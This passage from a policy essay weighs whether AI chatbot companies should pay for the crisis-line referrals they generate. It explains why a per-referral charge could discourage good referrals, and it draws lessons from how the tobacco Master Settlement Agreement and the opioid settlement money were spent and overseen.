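A crisis line exists to hear from people in crisis, so a company that sends them there is helping it do its job. Family doctors refer patients to hospitals without getting a bill. Supporters of payment can reply that a doctor makes a few referrals a day, while a company with a billion users can change the demand on a national service by moving a button. But Google's hotline panels can do the same, so anyone who makes this argument should be willing to charge Google too. Otherwise, they need to show that long chatbot conversations do harm that search results don't, which brings them back to the polluter argument.

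A related objection is that most of the distress comes before the chat. *The Question Isn't Why People Turn to AI for Mental Health Support* (Thompson, 2026), published by the British self-harm charity Harmless, says people turn to AI because they have nowhere else to go. This is a good reason not to bill OpenAI for every suicidal person who uses ChatGPT, but the company would still owe for any harm ChatGPT adds, just as a driver who hits a man with a limp owes him for the broken arm but not for the limp. A fair bill would also give credit for help. In the survey by Mental Health UK, 20 percent of those who had used chatbots for support said this had helped them avoid a potential crisis.

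Many people would rather fund crisis care from general taxation, since anyone may need it and its budget shouldn't depend on the fortunes of a few companies. But legislatures often don't provide the money. In May 2026, 25 states had no plans to pass funding legislation for 988, according to The Washington Times. Georgetown CCF's *988 mental health crisis line evolves nationally states seek stable funding* (2025) argues for a wider mix of funding sources. A levy could be one of them, as long as legislatures didn't cut their own contributions in response.

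Customers might end up paying the charge, as they do with the 988 fees on their monthly phone bills (Mundell, 2026, *Small Fees on Your Phone Bill Could Help Prevent Suicides*). For Pigou, this would be part of the charge's purpose, because a harmful product should cost more. The amounts would also be small. The middle estimate in the previous section was $36 million a year, or less than 4 cents for each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users. Even the high estimate of $950 million comes to 95 cents per user, which is less than the lowest state phone fee of 12 cents a month, or $1.44 a year. If only subscribers paid, each would pay more. A company could also recover the money by limiting free accounts, which would hurt people who cannot afford other help.

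Payment might also look like a licence to harm. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied Israeli day-care centres that began fining parents for collecting their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could buy. An AI company might treat a levy the same way, or cite it in court as proof that it had met its responsibilities. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by keeping safety rules in force alongside the levy and stating that payment is no defence to a lawsuit. They could do little to stop a company from gaining good publicity by having its logo on a crisis line's website.

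### Do compulsory referrals help users?

Some critics think referrals can do harm. Miers and Yeh expect companies that fear lawsuits to push the 988 crisis line on users who never mentioned suicide, or to cut conversations off. They argue that both responses can cause shame and deepen hopelessness, and that some people avoid 988 because they fear it will send the police, although the line treats that as a last resort. They contrast automatic referrals with a common form of suicide prevention training that teaches people to build trust before offering help.

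Kaveladze and colleagues share some of these concerns, especially for users who have had bad experiences with a crisis line. They suggest protecting developers from some liability if their products follow agreed guidelines on crisis support. A chatbot could then keep talking to the user while helping them find a person to speak to.

The American Medical Association's *Millions use chatbots mental health accountability can't wait* calls for chatbots to refer users immediately to resources such as crisis hotlines when they recognize signs of crisis. In the American survey that Kaveladze and colleagues cite, most people who had used a chatbot in a crisis also wanted as much help as possible, including referrals to outside resources. The argument that automatic notices do harm rests largely on plausible reasoning and individual reactions. Nobody seems to have tested whether users who get such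 a notice fare worse than those whose chatbot keeps talking and suggests a crisis line later.

If the critics are right that users find the notices insulting, crisis lines have a weaker claim to compensation. Users who feel insulted will mostly not call, so showing them a notice costs the line little or nothing. The claim is strongest where referrals persuade people to call, so it is hard to design a charge that does not discourage good referrals.

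### Why a charge per referral backfires

Charging companies for each referral seems fair at first, because companies that create more work for crisis lines would pay more. Suppose 100,000 people in a state write to one company's chatbot about suicide in a year, and the chatbot detects 80,000 of them and refers each one once to a crisis line. If 3 percent of those referred contact the line and each contact costs $100, the line spends $240,000 on 2,400 contacts. A charge of $3 per referral would cover this exactly.

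The company could then make its detector less sensitive, so that the chatbot refers only 40,000 people. Its bill would fall by $120,000. The crisis line's costs would fall by the same amount, but only because 1,200 fewer people would speak to a counsellor. If each conversation is worth $500 to the caller and those around them, the lost conversations would have been worth $600,000, five times what the company saves.

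Charging for contacts instead of referrals would create another problem, because the company would owe more if its referrals worked better. Suppose it built the kind of direct hand-off that Whiteside and the Jed Foundation want, and uptake rose from 3 to 10 percent as a result. Contacts would rise from 2,400 to 8,000, and the company would owe $560,000 more.

| What the company does | People referred | People who contact the line | Bill at $3 per referral | Bill at $100 per contact |
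|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a notice to 80% of users in distress | 80,000 | 2,400 | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Shows a notice to 40% | 40,000 | 1,200 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Offers 80% a direct hand-off | 80,000 | 8,000 | $240,000 | $800,000 |
| Refers nobody | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |

A company could avoid either charge by referring nobody, and it would then owe nothing however much harm its chatbot did. Pigou's tax falls on the activity that causes the harm, but these charges would fall on referrals, which are part of the remedy.

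The law limits how far a company could cut referrals to save money. New York's maximum penalty of $15,000 a day comes to almost $5.5 million over a year. If the state in the example had the same penalty, even a 5 percent chance of paying it for a full year would cost the company more, on average, than the $240,000 it would save by referring nobody.

But a company could cut its referrals without clearly breaking the law. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts, which leaves room for a less sensitive detector. Hanson notes that other states require "evidence-based methods" without making clear what would satisfy a regulator. In one test Hanson describes, a user mentioned wondering about death lately, and the chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. Such cases are difficult to detect, and if companies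 were charged per referral, each case they detected and referred would also cost them money.

At $3 per referral, a large company might not bother to change anything, since one lawsuit over a death could cost far more than the whole bill. The temptation to use the less sensitive detector would grow if a legislature raised the charge to cover treatment after the call. At $50 per referral, that detector would save $2 million a year in this one state.

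A small charge for each referral would be a poor way to discourage unnecessary ones, though it might appeal to someone who agrees with Miers and Yeh that fear of lawsuits pushes companies to refer too many people. Users dismiss most unnecessary notices, so these cost a crisis line nothing, but the company would pay as much for each of them as for a notice that led someone to call.

A charge based on revenue or total users would not discourage referrals, because a company would owe the same amount whether it referred 80,000 people or none. It would not reward good referrals either, and a company with a dangerous chatbot would pay as much as a careful company of the same size.

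## What did the US tobacco settlement pay for?

The settlement paid mostly for things other than reducing smoking. Between 2000 and 2005, American states put 3.5 percent of the money into tobacco control and more than six times as much into covering budget shortfalls. The little that went to anti-smoking programmes seems to have done a lot of good, and the price rise that financed the settlement also reduced smoking.

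The settlement charged cigarette makers according to how much they sold. This avoided the main fault of a charge per referral, which is that a company can cut its bill by doing less to help its customers. But it gave the states a financial interest in cigarette sales.

### What the companies agreed to pay

In the mid-1990s, states began suing cigarette makers to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. They alleged that the companies had hidden the dangers of smoking, manipulated nicotine levels to keep people addicted and conspired to keep less risky products off the market. In November 1998, 46 states settled with Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard in the Master Settlement Agreement. Florida, Minnesota, Mississippi and Texas had already settled separately. Under the agreement, the companies were expected to pay $206 billion over the first 25 years, according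 to the American Museum of Tort Law's *’98 Tobacco Settlement*. The payments continue for as long as the companies sell cigarettes in the United States.

In return, the states gave up their claims for the health costs of smoking, including future costs. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an anti-smoking group, explains in its summary of the agreement that individual smokers can still sue. The companies also accepted limits on marketing, including bans on billboards and cartoon characters, and closed the Council for Tobacco Research, through which they had funded science.

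Each year's payment is a base amount adjusted upward for inflation, by at least 3 percent a year, and downward when the companies sell fewer cigarettes. Ignoring the formula's finer points, with the minimum 3 percent increase, a 2 percent fall in sales would still let the payment grow by about 1 percent, while a 6 percent fall would shrink it by about 3 percent. *Tobacco Settlement*, Shames's 2007 Senate testimony for GAO, cites a forecast closer to the slower decline, with Americans smoking 33 percent fewer cigarettes in 2020 than in 1999.

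Cigarette consumption fell by more than half between 1998 and 2019, according to *The Master Settlement Agreement*, an account by the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). By April 2026, more than 27 years after the settlement was signed, the companies had paid $176.4 billion, according to NAAG's *Payments to States since Inception through April 21 2026* (2026). That is still less than the states had expected to receive in the first 25 years.

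The companies raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack as soon as they signed, so smokers provided much of the money. The settlement worked rather like a cigarette tax that the companies collected for the states.

The states could spend their payments on anything, although the preamble to the California Attorney General's copy of the *Master Settlement Agreement* mentions "significant funding for the advancement of public health". The companies, however, had to refrain from lobbying for uses unrelated to tobacco or health. State legislatures still spent money on such uses, which is partly why the later opioid settlements include spending rules.

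### Where the states spent it

GAO surveyed the 46 states every year and sorted their answers into 13 categories, some of which the table combines. The total includes money that states raised by borrowing against future payments.

| Use, fiscal years 2000 to 2005 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Health care, insurance and research | $16.8 billion | 30.0% |
| Budget shortfalls | $12.8 billion | 22.9% |
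| Not yet allocated | $6.6 billion | 11.9% |
| General purposes | $4.0 billion | 7.1% |
| Infrastructure | $3.4 billion | 6.0% |
| Education | $3.1 billion | 5.5% |
| Repaying bonds backed by the settlement | $3.0 billion | 5.4% |
| Tobacco growers and tobacco-growing regions | $2.0 billion | 3.6% |
| Tobacco control | $1.9 billion | 3.5% |
| Social services, reserves and tax cuts | $2.4 billion | 4.3% |

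Tobacco growers and their regions got slightly more than the programmes meant to reduce smoking.

States allocated the largest share of the money to health care, but it is hard to tell how much new care it paid for. The category includes Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and settlement money may have replaced some of what states already spent on it. GAO asked the states how they had allocated the payments, but that doesn't show what they would have spent without the settlement.

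Budget shortfalls left less of the settlement money for other uses. In fiscal 2004, the states used 44 percent of the money to cover shortfalls and about 2 percent for tobacco control. The following year, only four states used it for shortfalls, but others added it to their general funds. Massachusetts added nearly $255 million, almost its entire payment.

Legislatures in 30 states passed laws restricting how the settlement money could be used, and voters did so in six. But a legislature can usually rewrite its own restrictions, and the restrictions did not necessarily limit spending to health. North Dakota's attorney general, Heidi Heitkamp, advised lawmakers to put the money in a separate tobacco account instead of the general fund, according to a state legislative hearing record. In fiscal 2005, the state spent about $10.5 million, more than a third of its settlement payments, on water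 projects.

States still spend little on tobacco prevention. In fiscal 2026 they budgeted $728.6 million to prevent tobacco use and help people quit, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children*. That is 22 percent of the $3.3 billion a year that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends for all states combined. Only Maine meets its recommended level, and 17 states spend less than a tenth of theirs.

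States can afford to spend more on tobacco prevention. They expect about $7 billion from tobacco settlements this fiscal year and $14.7 billion from tobacco taxes, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Total FY2026 State Tobacco Prevention Spending vs. State Tobacco Revenue*. About 15 percent of that total would cover all the prevention spending the CDC recommends. Some states spend very little. In 2025, Georgia received $139.4 million from the settlement and spent $2.1 million on prevention, according to a Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids table of payments and spending.

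The CDC's figure is an imperfect benchmark. The agency set it in 2014, when about 17 percent of adults smoked, and fewer than 10 percent do now. The CDC is unlikely to revise it soon, because the government dismissed nearly all the staff of the agency's smoking office in April 2025, as the American Lung Association's *State of Tobacco Control 2026* (2026) reports. But the trend in state spending leads to a similar conclusion. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Total State Tobacco Prevention Spending* reports that states spent $749.7 million in 2002 and $456.7 million in 2012. Consumer prices have risen by roughly 80 percent since 2002, so this year's $728.6 million is worth little more than half of what states spent then.

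### What the "truth" campaign achieved

One part of the settlement had a fixed purpose. The companies had to pay for a national foundation to reduce youth smoking, which opened as the American Legacy Foundation and is now called Truth Initiative. Associations of attorneys general, governors and state legislators each chose two of its eleven directors, and those six chose the other five, so the companies chose none.

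In 2000 the foundation launched "truth", an advertising campaign for teenagers at risk of smoking. Its ads attacked the tobacco industry's conduct instead of telling teenagers what to do. In the best-known ad, young people piled 1,200 body bags outside a cigarette maker's headquarters to represent one day's deaths from tobacco.

Farrelly, Davis and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence of a dose-response relationship between 'truth' antismoking ads and youth smoking*, tested whether the campaign worked. They used a national survey of about 50,000 school students each spring from 1997 to 2002. The campaign ran more heavily in some television markets than in others, so they could check whether smoking fell faster where teenagers had more chances to see the ads. They adjusted for cigarette prices, state spending on tobacco control, and differences between students and between markets.

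The share of students who had smoked in the past month fell from 25.3 percent in 1999 to 18.0 percent in 2002. Farrelly and colleagues estimated that it would have fallen only to 19.6 percent without the campaign. By that estimate, the campaign caused about 22 percent of the decline. According to CrimeSolutions, a Justice Department database of programme evaluations, this amounts to roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers in 2002.

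If that estimate is right, the campaign was good value. The agreement set the foundation's public education payments at $1.15 billion up to the spring of 2002. Even if the foundation had spent all of it on "truth", the campaign would have cost about $3,800 for each young person who was not smoking that year because of it.

The estimate could still be wrong. Nobody assigned the advertisements to markets at random, so places that received more of them may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Youth smoking was already falling before the campaign began, though more slowly. Cheryl Healton, who co-wrote the study, was president of the foundation, which had an obvious interest in a good result.

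A second study by Farrelly's team, published in 2009, followed the same 8,904 young people for several years, which is a better way to learn who starts smoking. According to CrimeSolutions, the risk of starting was 20 percent lower for each 10,000 rating points of exposure (about 100 viewings per teenager). The team estimated that the campaign led to about 456,000 fewer smokers between 2000 and 2004. However, they counted anyone who tried a first cigarette as having started, and many who try one never become regular smokers.

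Colston, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking*, found no such effect among older teenagers. Students at the end of high school in areas with more "truth" and state advertising were no less likely to smoke for the first time, or to start smoking daily, in the next year or two. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier results, since the campaign may have worked on younger teenagers, but it suggests that any effect of seeing the advertisements at 18 faded quickly.

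Who ran the advertising may also have mattered. Philip Morris ran its own youth campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke". Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, found that young people who remembered the "truth" campaign were less likely to start smoking. Those who remembered the Philip Morris campaign were no less likely to start, and more of them intended to smoke soon. Memory is a weak measure of exposure, because teenagers who are already curious about smoking may pay more attention to advertisements about it. Still, these findings are some evidence against letting an industry design the programmes it pays for.

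### What happened when states cut their programmes

The best evidence on state programmes comes from California, which began funding its own with a tax several years before the settlement. In 1988, voters approved Proposition 99, which added 25 cents to the tax on a pack of cigarettes and set aside 5 cents of it for anti-tobacco education. Fichtenberg and Glantz (2000), in *Association of the California Tobacco Control Program with Declines in Cigarette Consumption*, compared trends in California with those in the rest of the country. They estimated that 33,300 fewer Californians died of heart disease between 1989 and 1997 than if the earlier trend had continued.

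The tax rise and the education programme began together, so that figure alone cannot show which of them saved the lives. Their effects are easier to separate after 1992, when the state began cutting the programme back, partly to spend the money on medical care, but kept the tax in place. Smoking and heart deaths kept falling faster than in the rest of the country, but by a smaller margin than before. Fichtenberg and Glantz linked the weaker programme to 8,300 more deaths than would have occurred if it had stayed as effective as it was at first.

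This supports the view that the programme did something the tax did not. But the study covers only one state, and the effect of a price rise can be large at first and then wear off, which would also produce a slowdown. The statistical evidence was also only moderately strong, since chance alone would produce a change at least as large as the slowdown in heart deaths about 3 percent of the time.

A later estimate is much larger. Lightwood and Glantz (2013), in *The Effect of the California Tobacco Control Program on Smoking*, calculated that the programme cost $2.4 billion between 1989 and 2008 and saved $134 billion in health spending, or about $56 for every dollar spent. They compared California with 38 states that had no substantial programme before 2000 (UCSF, *California's Tobacco Control Program Generates Huge Health Care Savings*, 2013).

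The $134 billion estimate looks too high. About 64 percent of it comes from smokers who cut down without quitting. In the model, each pack a year that the average smoker gave up lowered health spending by $3.14 for every person in the state, or about $21 per pack if 15 percent of the population smoked. Part of the estimated saving may be due to something else that made California's health costs grow more slowly than other states'. Even if the programme were 90 percent less effective than Lightwood and Glantz estimated, it would still have saved more than five times what it cost.

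Arizona's programme also seems to have worked. An evidence table from The Community Guide, a collection of reviews of public health research, describes a study covering 1976 to 2004. Each extra dollar per person that Arizona had spent on tobacco control, compared with other states, was associated with a drop of 0.19 packs of cigarettes per person per year. The estimate was imprecise, with a range of about 0.04 to 0.34 packs.

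Florida's antitobacco campaign was the model for the national "truth" campaign, but the state ended it after only a few years. Dietz, Westphal and colleagues (2010), in *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use Following the Dismantling of an Antitobacco Media*, surveyed about 1,800 young people by telephone in 2004 and again in 2006. Youth smoking was still falling in 2004, but by 2006 it had risen significantly among those aged 16 and over. The study had no comparison state, so the rise could have had other causes. If ending the campaign was the cause, a legislature that checked the results a year later might have concluded that the cut did no harm.

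### Why the foundation's payments stopped

The agreement required the main payments to the foundation for only five years. The companies owed it $250 million in 1999 and $300 million a year from 2000 to 2003 for public education. They also owed it $25 million a year until 2008. These payments totaled $1.7 billion before adjustments, less than 1 percent of the $206 billion expected from the whole settlement.

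After 2003, the companies had to pay another $300 million a year only if the manufacturers in the settlement had held at least 99.05 percent of the cigarette market the year before. Price increases to pay for the settlement had made this unlikely, because companies outside the settlement could sell cheaper brands. The signatories' share fell below the threshold, and the payments stopped. The foundation kept operating on its savings and investment income.

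The condition also made the foundation's income depend on whether the companies it was attacking kept almost the entire market. Another clause prohibited the foundation from using its public education money for any "personal attack on, or vilification of" a company. Cigarette makers used this clause to try to stop some of the foundation's advertisements. Lorillard sued the foundation over them and lost in 2006, after the large payments had ended.

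### Selling the future payments

To get their money sooner, 15 states raised about $16 billion between 2000 and 2005 through securitisation, selling investors the right to some of their future settlement payments.

In 2002, Washington State sold part of its future settlement payments to a public body it had set up, the Tobacco Settlement Authority, which borrowed the purchase money from investors. The Authority bought the first $30 million to arrive before July 2003 and 29.2 percent of everything after that, according to its official statement (Tobacco Settlement Authority, 2002).

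Based on NAAG's record of payments to Washington, the 29.2 percent share came to about $430 million from 2004 to 2013. With the initial $30 million, the state had given up about $460 million. The Authority still had not finished repaying investors. In 2013 it replaced the old bonds with new ones backed by the same 29.2 percent (Tobacco Settlement Authority, 2013).

A simplified example shows why the debt lasts so long. Washington's pledged share averaged $43 million a year over that decade. Investors who wanted a 6 percent return would pay the state about $493 million up front for 20 years of such payments, which would total $860 million. This could be a good deal if the state built a hospital that lasted 40 years, but if it used the money to close one year's deficit, it would face the next deficit with $43 million less to spend.

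Some states sold far more of their settlement payments than Washington did. In fiscal 2005, California, Rhode Island, South Carolina and Wisconsin used all their payments to repay investors, and New Jersey used nearly all. Smokers in those states were still paying the higher prices, but the states had to fund any anti-smoking programmes from other sources.

A state that sells its settlement payments can become less dependent on cigarette sales if investors bear the loss when sales fall. But the state still bears that risk on any payments it keeps, and Washington kept 70.8 percent. It also bears the risk on the payments it sold if it promised to make up any shortfall for investors.

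### When the states needed Philip Morris to survive

In March 2003, an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes. To appeal, the company first had to post a bond, which the judge set at $12 billion, to guarantee that the winners would be paid if the appeal failed. Philip Morris warned that the bond could bankrupt it and prevent it from making its next settlement payment.

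More than 30 states then asked for a smaller bond. They had settled their own claims against Philip Morris less than five years earlier, and now they were siding with the company against smokers who said it had deceived them. The judge reduced the bond, and in 2005 the Illinois Supreme Court threw out the verdict.

The states had a reasonable case, since a bankrupt company might also have paid the smokers little. But many had already budgeted for the settlement money or promised it to investors. A state with no income from Philip Morris would have had much less reason to get involved.

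The agreement also gave states a reason to protect the market share of the companies that signed it. If those companies lost customers to manufacturers outside the settlement, they could reduce their payments to the states. A state could avoid the reduction by passing and enforcing a law that made those manufacturers put a similar amount per cigarette into escrow. Every state in the settlement passed one. These laws shielded the settling companies from competition, but they probably also helped public health by keeping very cheap cigarettes off the market.

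This part of the agreement led to decades of disputes. In 2006, several companies held back about $800 million because they had lost market share, and many states sued to recover it. Washington recovered more than $277 million from R.J. Reynolds and others in 2025, then about $66 million from Philip Morris in 2026, according to The Seattle Medium's *Washington State To Receive $66 Million From Philip Morris In Tobacco Settlement*.

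Dependence on settlement money has not stopped states from acting against smoking. California voters approved a $2 rise in the cigarette tax in 2016, even though lower sales would reduce the state's settlement income. The increase has provided money for the state's tobacco programme since 2018, as *Tobacco policy coverage in California jurisdictions* describes. But tobacco taxes also give states a financial interest in sales, and states now get about twice as much from these taxes as from settlements.

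### Did higher prices do the work anyway?

One defense of the settlement is that it reduced smoking however the states spent the money. Cigarette consumption fell by about 6.5 percent in 1999, and Shames attributed most of that to the companies' price rises. As Pigou's argument predicts, many people would have smoked less even if every state had spent its payments on water projects.

Later evidence supports the argument. *Cigarette Pack Prices and Sales Following Policy Changes in California, 2011-2018* (2020) examined the combined effect of California's $2 tax rise and a law raising the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21. The researchers used data from other states to model a California that had made neither change. By 2018, a pack cost $1.89 more in the real California than in the model, and sales were 16.6 percent lower. Some smokers may have bought cigarettes in neighbouring states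 instead of quitting, so smoking probably fell by less than sales did.

Higher prices are a good argument for the settlement, but not for how the states spent the money. The studies of "truth" and of California's programme suggest that advertising and help with quitting reduced smoking beyond the effect of price alone. Smokers who couldn't quit also paid more for every pack, and in most states they got little help in return.

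An AI levy could not rely on the same defence. Under the middle estimate, it would cost only a few cents a year for each ChatGPT user, far too little to change how people use the product. And while most legislators want people to stop smoking, they don't want people to stop using chatbots. So if a state spent the proceeds on water projects, people in crisis would gain almost nothing.

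## Did opioid settlement money reach treatment?

In 2024, American state and local governments spent or committed nearly $2.7 billion from opioid settlements. About $615 million of that, or 23 percent, went to addiction treatment, according to KFF Health News' *Sock Hops and Concerts*. By comparison, tobacco control got 3.5 percent of the early tobacco settlement money. The opioid agreements' spending rules probably explain part of the difference. But governments can still use the money for treatment they were already funding, so nobody knows how much of the $615 million bought additional care.

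### What the companies owe

State and local governments filed thousands of lawsuits against companies that made, distributed and sold prescription painkillers, accusing them of fuelling an addiction crisis. The resulting settlements are worth nearly $60 billion, according to *Methodology* (2026) by Christine Minhee, an attorney who has run the website Opioid Settlement Tracker since 2019. Three drug distributors (McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen) agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years, and Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay up to $5 billion over a shorter period.

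Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, accounts for another $7.4 billion. The Supreme Court rejected an earlier bankruptcy plan in 2024 because it would have shielded the company's owners, the Sackler family, from lawsuits by people who had not agreed to it. Every state had approved a new plan by June 2025 (Minhee, 2025), and a bankruptcy judge approved it that November. The Sacklers are to pay most of the money, over 15 years.

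Tobacco settlement payments rise and fall with cigarette sales, but the opioid companies owe fixed amounts. A state therefore receives no extra settlement money when its residents buy more painkillers, though it still needs the companies to stay solvent. The Milbank Memorial Fund (2026) warns that the yearly opioid payments fall steeply before they end.

### Rules on spending

The negotiators wanted to avoid a repeat of the tobacco settlement, so the distributor and Johnson & Johnson agreements require at least 85 percent of the money to go to *opioid remediation*, meaning treatment, prevention and other efforts to reduce the harm from opioids. At least 70 percent must go to future remediation, though not necessarily to new programmes. Out of every $100 million, governments can use up to $15 million to repay themselves for what the crisis has already cost them, and up to $15 million for anything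 they like.

Exhibit E, a list attached to the agreements, sets out suitable uses. It gives priority to nine core strategies:

- drugs that reverse overdoses, such as naloxone
- medication and other treatment for addiction
- services for pregnant women and new mothers
- treatment for babies exposed to opioids in the womb
- recovery services and "warm hand-offs" into treatment
- treatment in jails and prisons
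- prevention
- syringe services
- data collection and research

A second, longer list sets out approved uses, and governments can also choose uses on neither list. *Leadership Vacuum* (Pattani, 2026) describes the lists as loose suggestions rather than strict requirements.

The agreements also had to divide the money between states and their cities and counties, many of which had brought their own lawsuits. By default, the state gets 15 percent, local governments get 15 percent, and 70 percent goes into an abatement account for future remediation. States could agree on a different split with their local governments. New Hampshire's state government controls 85 percent, while Louisiana gives 20 percent to its sheriffs. Pattani (2026) reports in *Alarm raised over local control of opioid cash in Indiana and elsewhere* that local officials control nearly half of the money nationwide.

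People who have been addicted to drugs have little formal say over opioid settlement money. Minhee found that advisory groups help decide how to spend about half of it but make the final decision on less than a fifth. Boards that reserve a seat for someone who uses or has used drugs oversee less than a seventh of the money.

### Where the money went

No government agency publishes full national accounts of settlement spending. The best record comes from KFF Health News, the newsroom of the health research organisation KFF, working with Johns Hopkins University's school of public health and the addiction charity Shatterproof. Each year the team searches government websites, files public records requests and categorises every expenditure it finds. Its latest database has about 17,500 entries and shows that governments spent or committed about $3.7 billion in 2025.

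According to Pattani's *Opioid Settlement Cash and Homelessness* (2026), more than $340 million of that, about 9 percent, went to housing and a similar amount to prevention. The 2024 data also include the amounts that went to treatment and overdose-reversal drugs.

| Use of settlement money in 2024 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Addiction treatment | $615 million | 23% |
| Overdose-reversal drugs and training | $279 million | 10% |
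| Preventing addiction | $237 million | 9% |
| Housing for people with addictions | $227 million | 8% |

The rest includes administrative costs, grants to public bodies that did not say how they would spend the money, and recovery services such as job training.

These amounts are approximate. KFF Health News counted firm commitments as spending, according to its *Opioid Settlement 2024 Expenditures Methodology* (2025). If a state promised $1 million for recovery housing from 2024 to 2026 without giving yearly amounts, it counted the full $1 million towards 2024. Some states report by fiscal year, so the same expenditure can appear in two years' databases. The increase from $2.7 billion to $3.7 billion may therefore overstate how much spending grew. KFF Health News also did not assess the quality of the programmes.

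About 20 percent of opioid settlement money in 2024 was untraceable through public records. The true figure is probably higher, because if the team found any spending information for the part that a state government or council controlled, it classed that whole part as traceable.

Governments were slow to spend much of the money. They received more than $6 billion in 2022 and 2023 and spent or committed about a third of it, according to KFF Health News. Maine still had nearly two-thirds of its money four years after payments began, according to the Boothbay Register's *New data shows Maine has yet to spend nearly two-thirds*. The city of Bangor had spent $37,000 of its $1.25 million. In Michigan, local governments had received $214 million by December 2025 and spent $38 million, and 75 of the 258 that reported had spent nothing, according to CBS News.

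Slow spending can be sensible. A county that hires ten counsellors with its first large payments may have to dismiss some when the payments shrink, so it could hire six and save the difference. Such caution would not explain why Bangor had spent only 3 percent of its money.

### Police equipment, concerts and rent

How much settlement money went to policing depends on how policing is defined. KFF Health News labels an expenditure as law enforcement if any of it goes to a police or sheriff's department or serves a police purpose. The label covers night-vision equipment, but also social workers who join officers on outreach and naloxone for deputies. It does not cover spending on jails.

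In Maine, police departments and jails received just over 40 percent of the opioid settlement money that local governments spent in 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Yet local governments spent the most on harm reduction and treatment. These categories can overlap, because jails can provide addiction medication and police departments can hand out naloxone. Louisiana's spending is harder to defend. Pattani, Zuraw and Botic (2026), in *A State Gave Sheriffs 20% of Its Opioid Settlement Cash*, found that millions of dollars went to police gear and technology instead of treatment.

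Some purchases had little to do with addiction. In 2025, Camden, New Jersey, spent $150,000 on street lighting, and Carmel, Indiana, spent $130,000 on surveillance cameras. Gilmer County, West Virginia, put $36,200 towards a pickleball court. Together these purchases made up less than 0.01% of the year's spending, though they are the examples people remember.

Officials often disagree about what the rules allow. Irvington, New Jersey, spent more than $600,000 of its settlement money in 2023 and 2024 on concerts meant to raise awareness of addiction, and some of that went to trailers for the performers. In 2025 the acting state comptroller, Kevin Walsh, called this a "misuse" of the money and asked the township to repay it. Irvington sued to block Walsh's report and lost. The township said that the concerts had reduced stigma, that staff had given out overdose-reversal drugs, and that at least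 four people had sought treatment on the spot. It also cited research, but some of it appeared irrelevant, including a study from rural Ghana.

Whether settlement money spent on housing reaches people with addiction depends heavily on who is eligible. Connecticut put $58.6 million into a programme that gives people a rent voucher, a case manager and money for costs such as a security deposit. Participants must have a verified substance use disorder. New Brunswick, New Jersey, spent $520,000 on "homeless services" and, when Pattani asked, did not specify which services it had paid for or how they related to addiction. The city's filing with New Jersey officials listed the spending as "budgetary offsets and allocations".

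### Who checks the spending

The main national agreements require governments to report only their spending on things other than opioid remediation. A county that classifies all its purchases as remediation, including concerts, therefore has nothing to report. Many states promised to publish more, but only seven had done so by late 2024, according to the Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association (2025). Alaska, Louisiana, Mississippi and Washington, D.C., had published nothing about their spending decisions.

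New Jersey was one of the seven, and it includes Camden, Irvington and New Brunswick. Its local governments may not be unusually wasteful. Public reports make bad purchases easier to find, so a state with no known scandals may just lack public reports.

Several states have since tightened their rules. Maine now requires 39 counties and municipalities to report their spending to the attorney general every January, and a university centre publishes the results. In 2025, New York made local governments publish their spending for the first time. According to HealthDay, the state's addiction agency collects links to these reports but does not check their accuracy or detail.

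*How North Carolina is Using Opioid Settlement Funds to Reduce Overdose Deaths* describes how the state oversees this money. Its Department of Justice enforces an agreement with local governments on how they use the funds, and the county association and the health department give them technical help. A team at the University of North Carolina publishes what each county has authorised and spent, so residents can see whether their county is leaving money unspent. This is good administration, but it doesn't show that the programmes work.

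In most places, enforcement depends on public pressure. Minhee has argued that the agreements leave enforcement to the political process rather than the courts. Public pressure may be enough to stop governments from spending settlement money on concerts again, but it is less likely to stop a budget change that closes no clinics and leaves the paperwork in order.

### When settlement money replaces other money

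Washington, D.C., moved at least $5.5 million in costs for addiction treatment centres and about $2.3 million of its share of Medicaid costs to its opioid settlement fund in its fiscal 2027 budget, according to KFF Health News' *Budget Battle Erupts in Nation’s Capital Over Opioid Settlement Money*. The city had long paid for both from its general budget.

A simplified version of the treatment budget shows the effect. It assumes that the centres had no other income and that their costs stayed the same.

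| | General budget | Settlement fund | Total for treatment centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | $5.5 million | $0 | $5.5 million |
| After the change | $0 | $5.5 million | $5.5 million |
| If the city had added the settlement money | $5.5 million | $5.5 million | $11 million |

After the change, the city has spent $5.5 million of settlement money on treatment, and an auditor could trace every dollar to a treatment centre. But the centres have no more money than before, and the city has $5.5 million to spend on something else. A spending database would still count the full amount as treatment, so the 23 percent figure for 2024 may overstate how much the settlements added to treatment funding.

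Under the city's law, settlement money "shall supplement, and not supplant" other funding. The chair of the council's health committee and the city's attorney general wrote to the Department of Behavioral Health to question the spending, especially the Medicaid payment. The department replied that it was committed to following the law, that the council had approved the budget, and that the treatment providers had served nearly 9,800 people the year before.

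The department would have a better defence if the city had been about to close the centres for lack of money, because the settlement would then have saved treatment. Chad Jackson, who chairs the city's advisory commission on the fund, thinks the city would have paid anyway because it had to. To prove that a government has broken a ban on replacing existing funding with settlement money, someone has to show what it would have spent without the settlement, and the government can always claim that its budget was tight.

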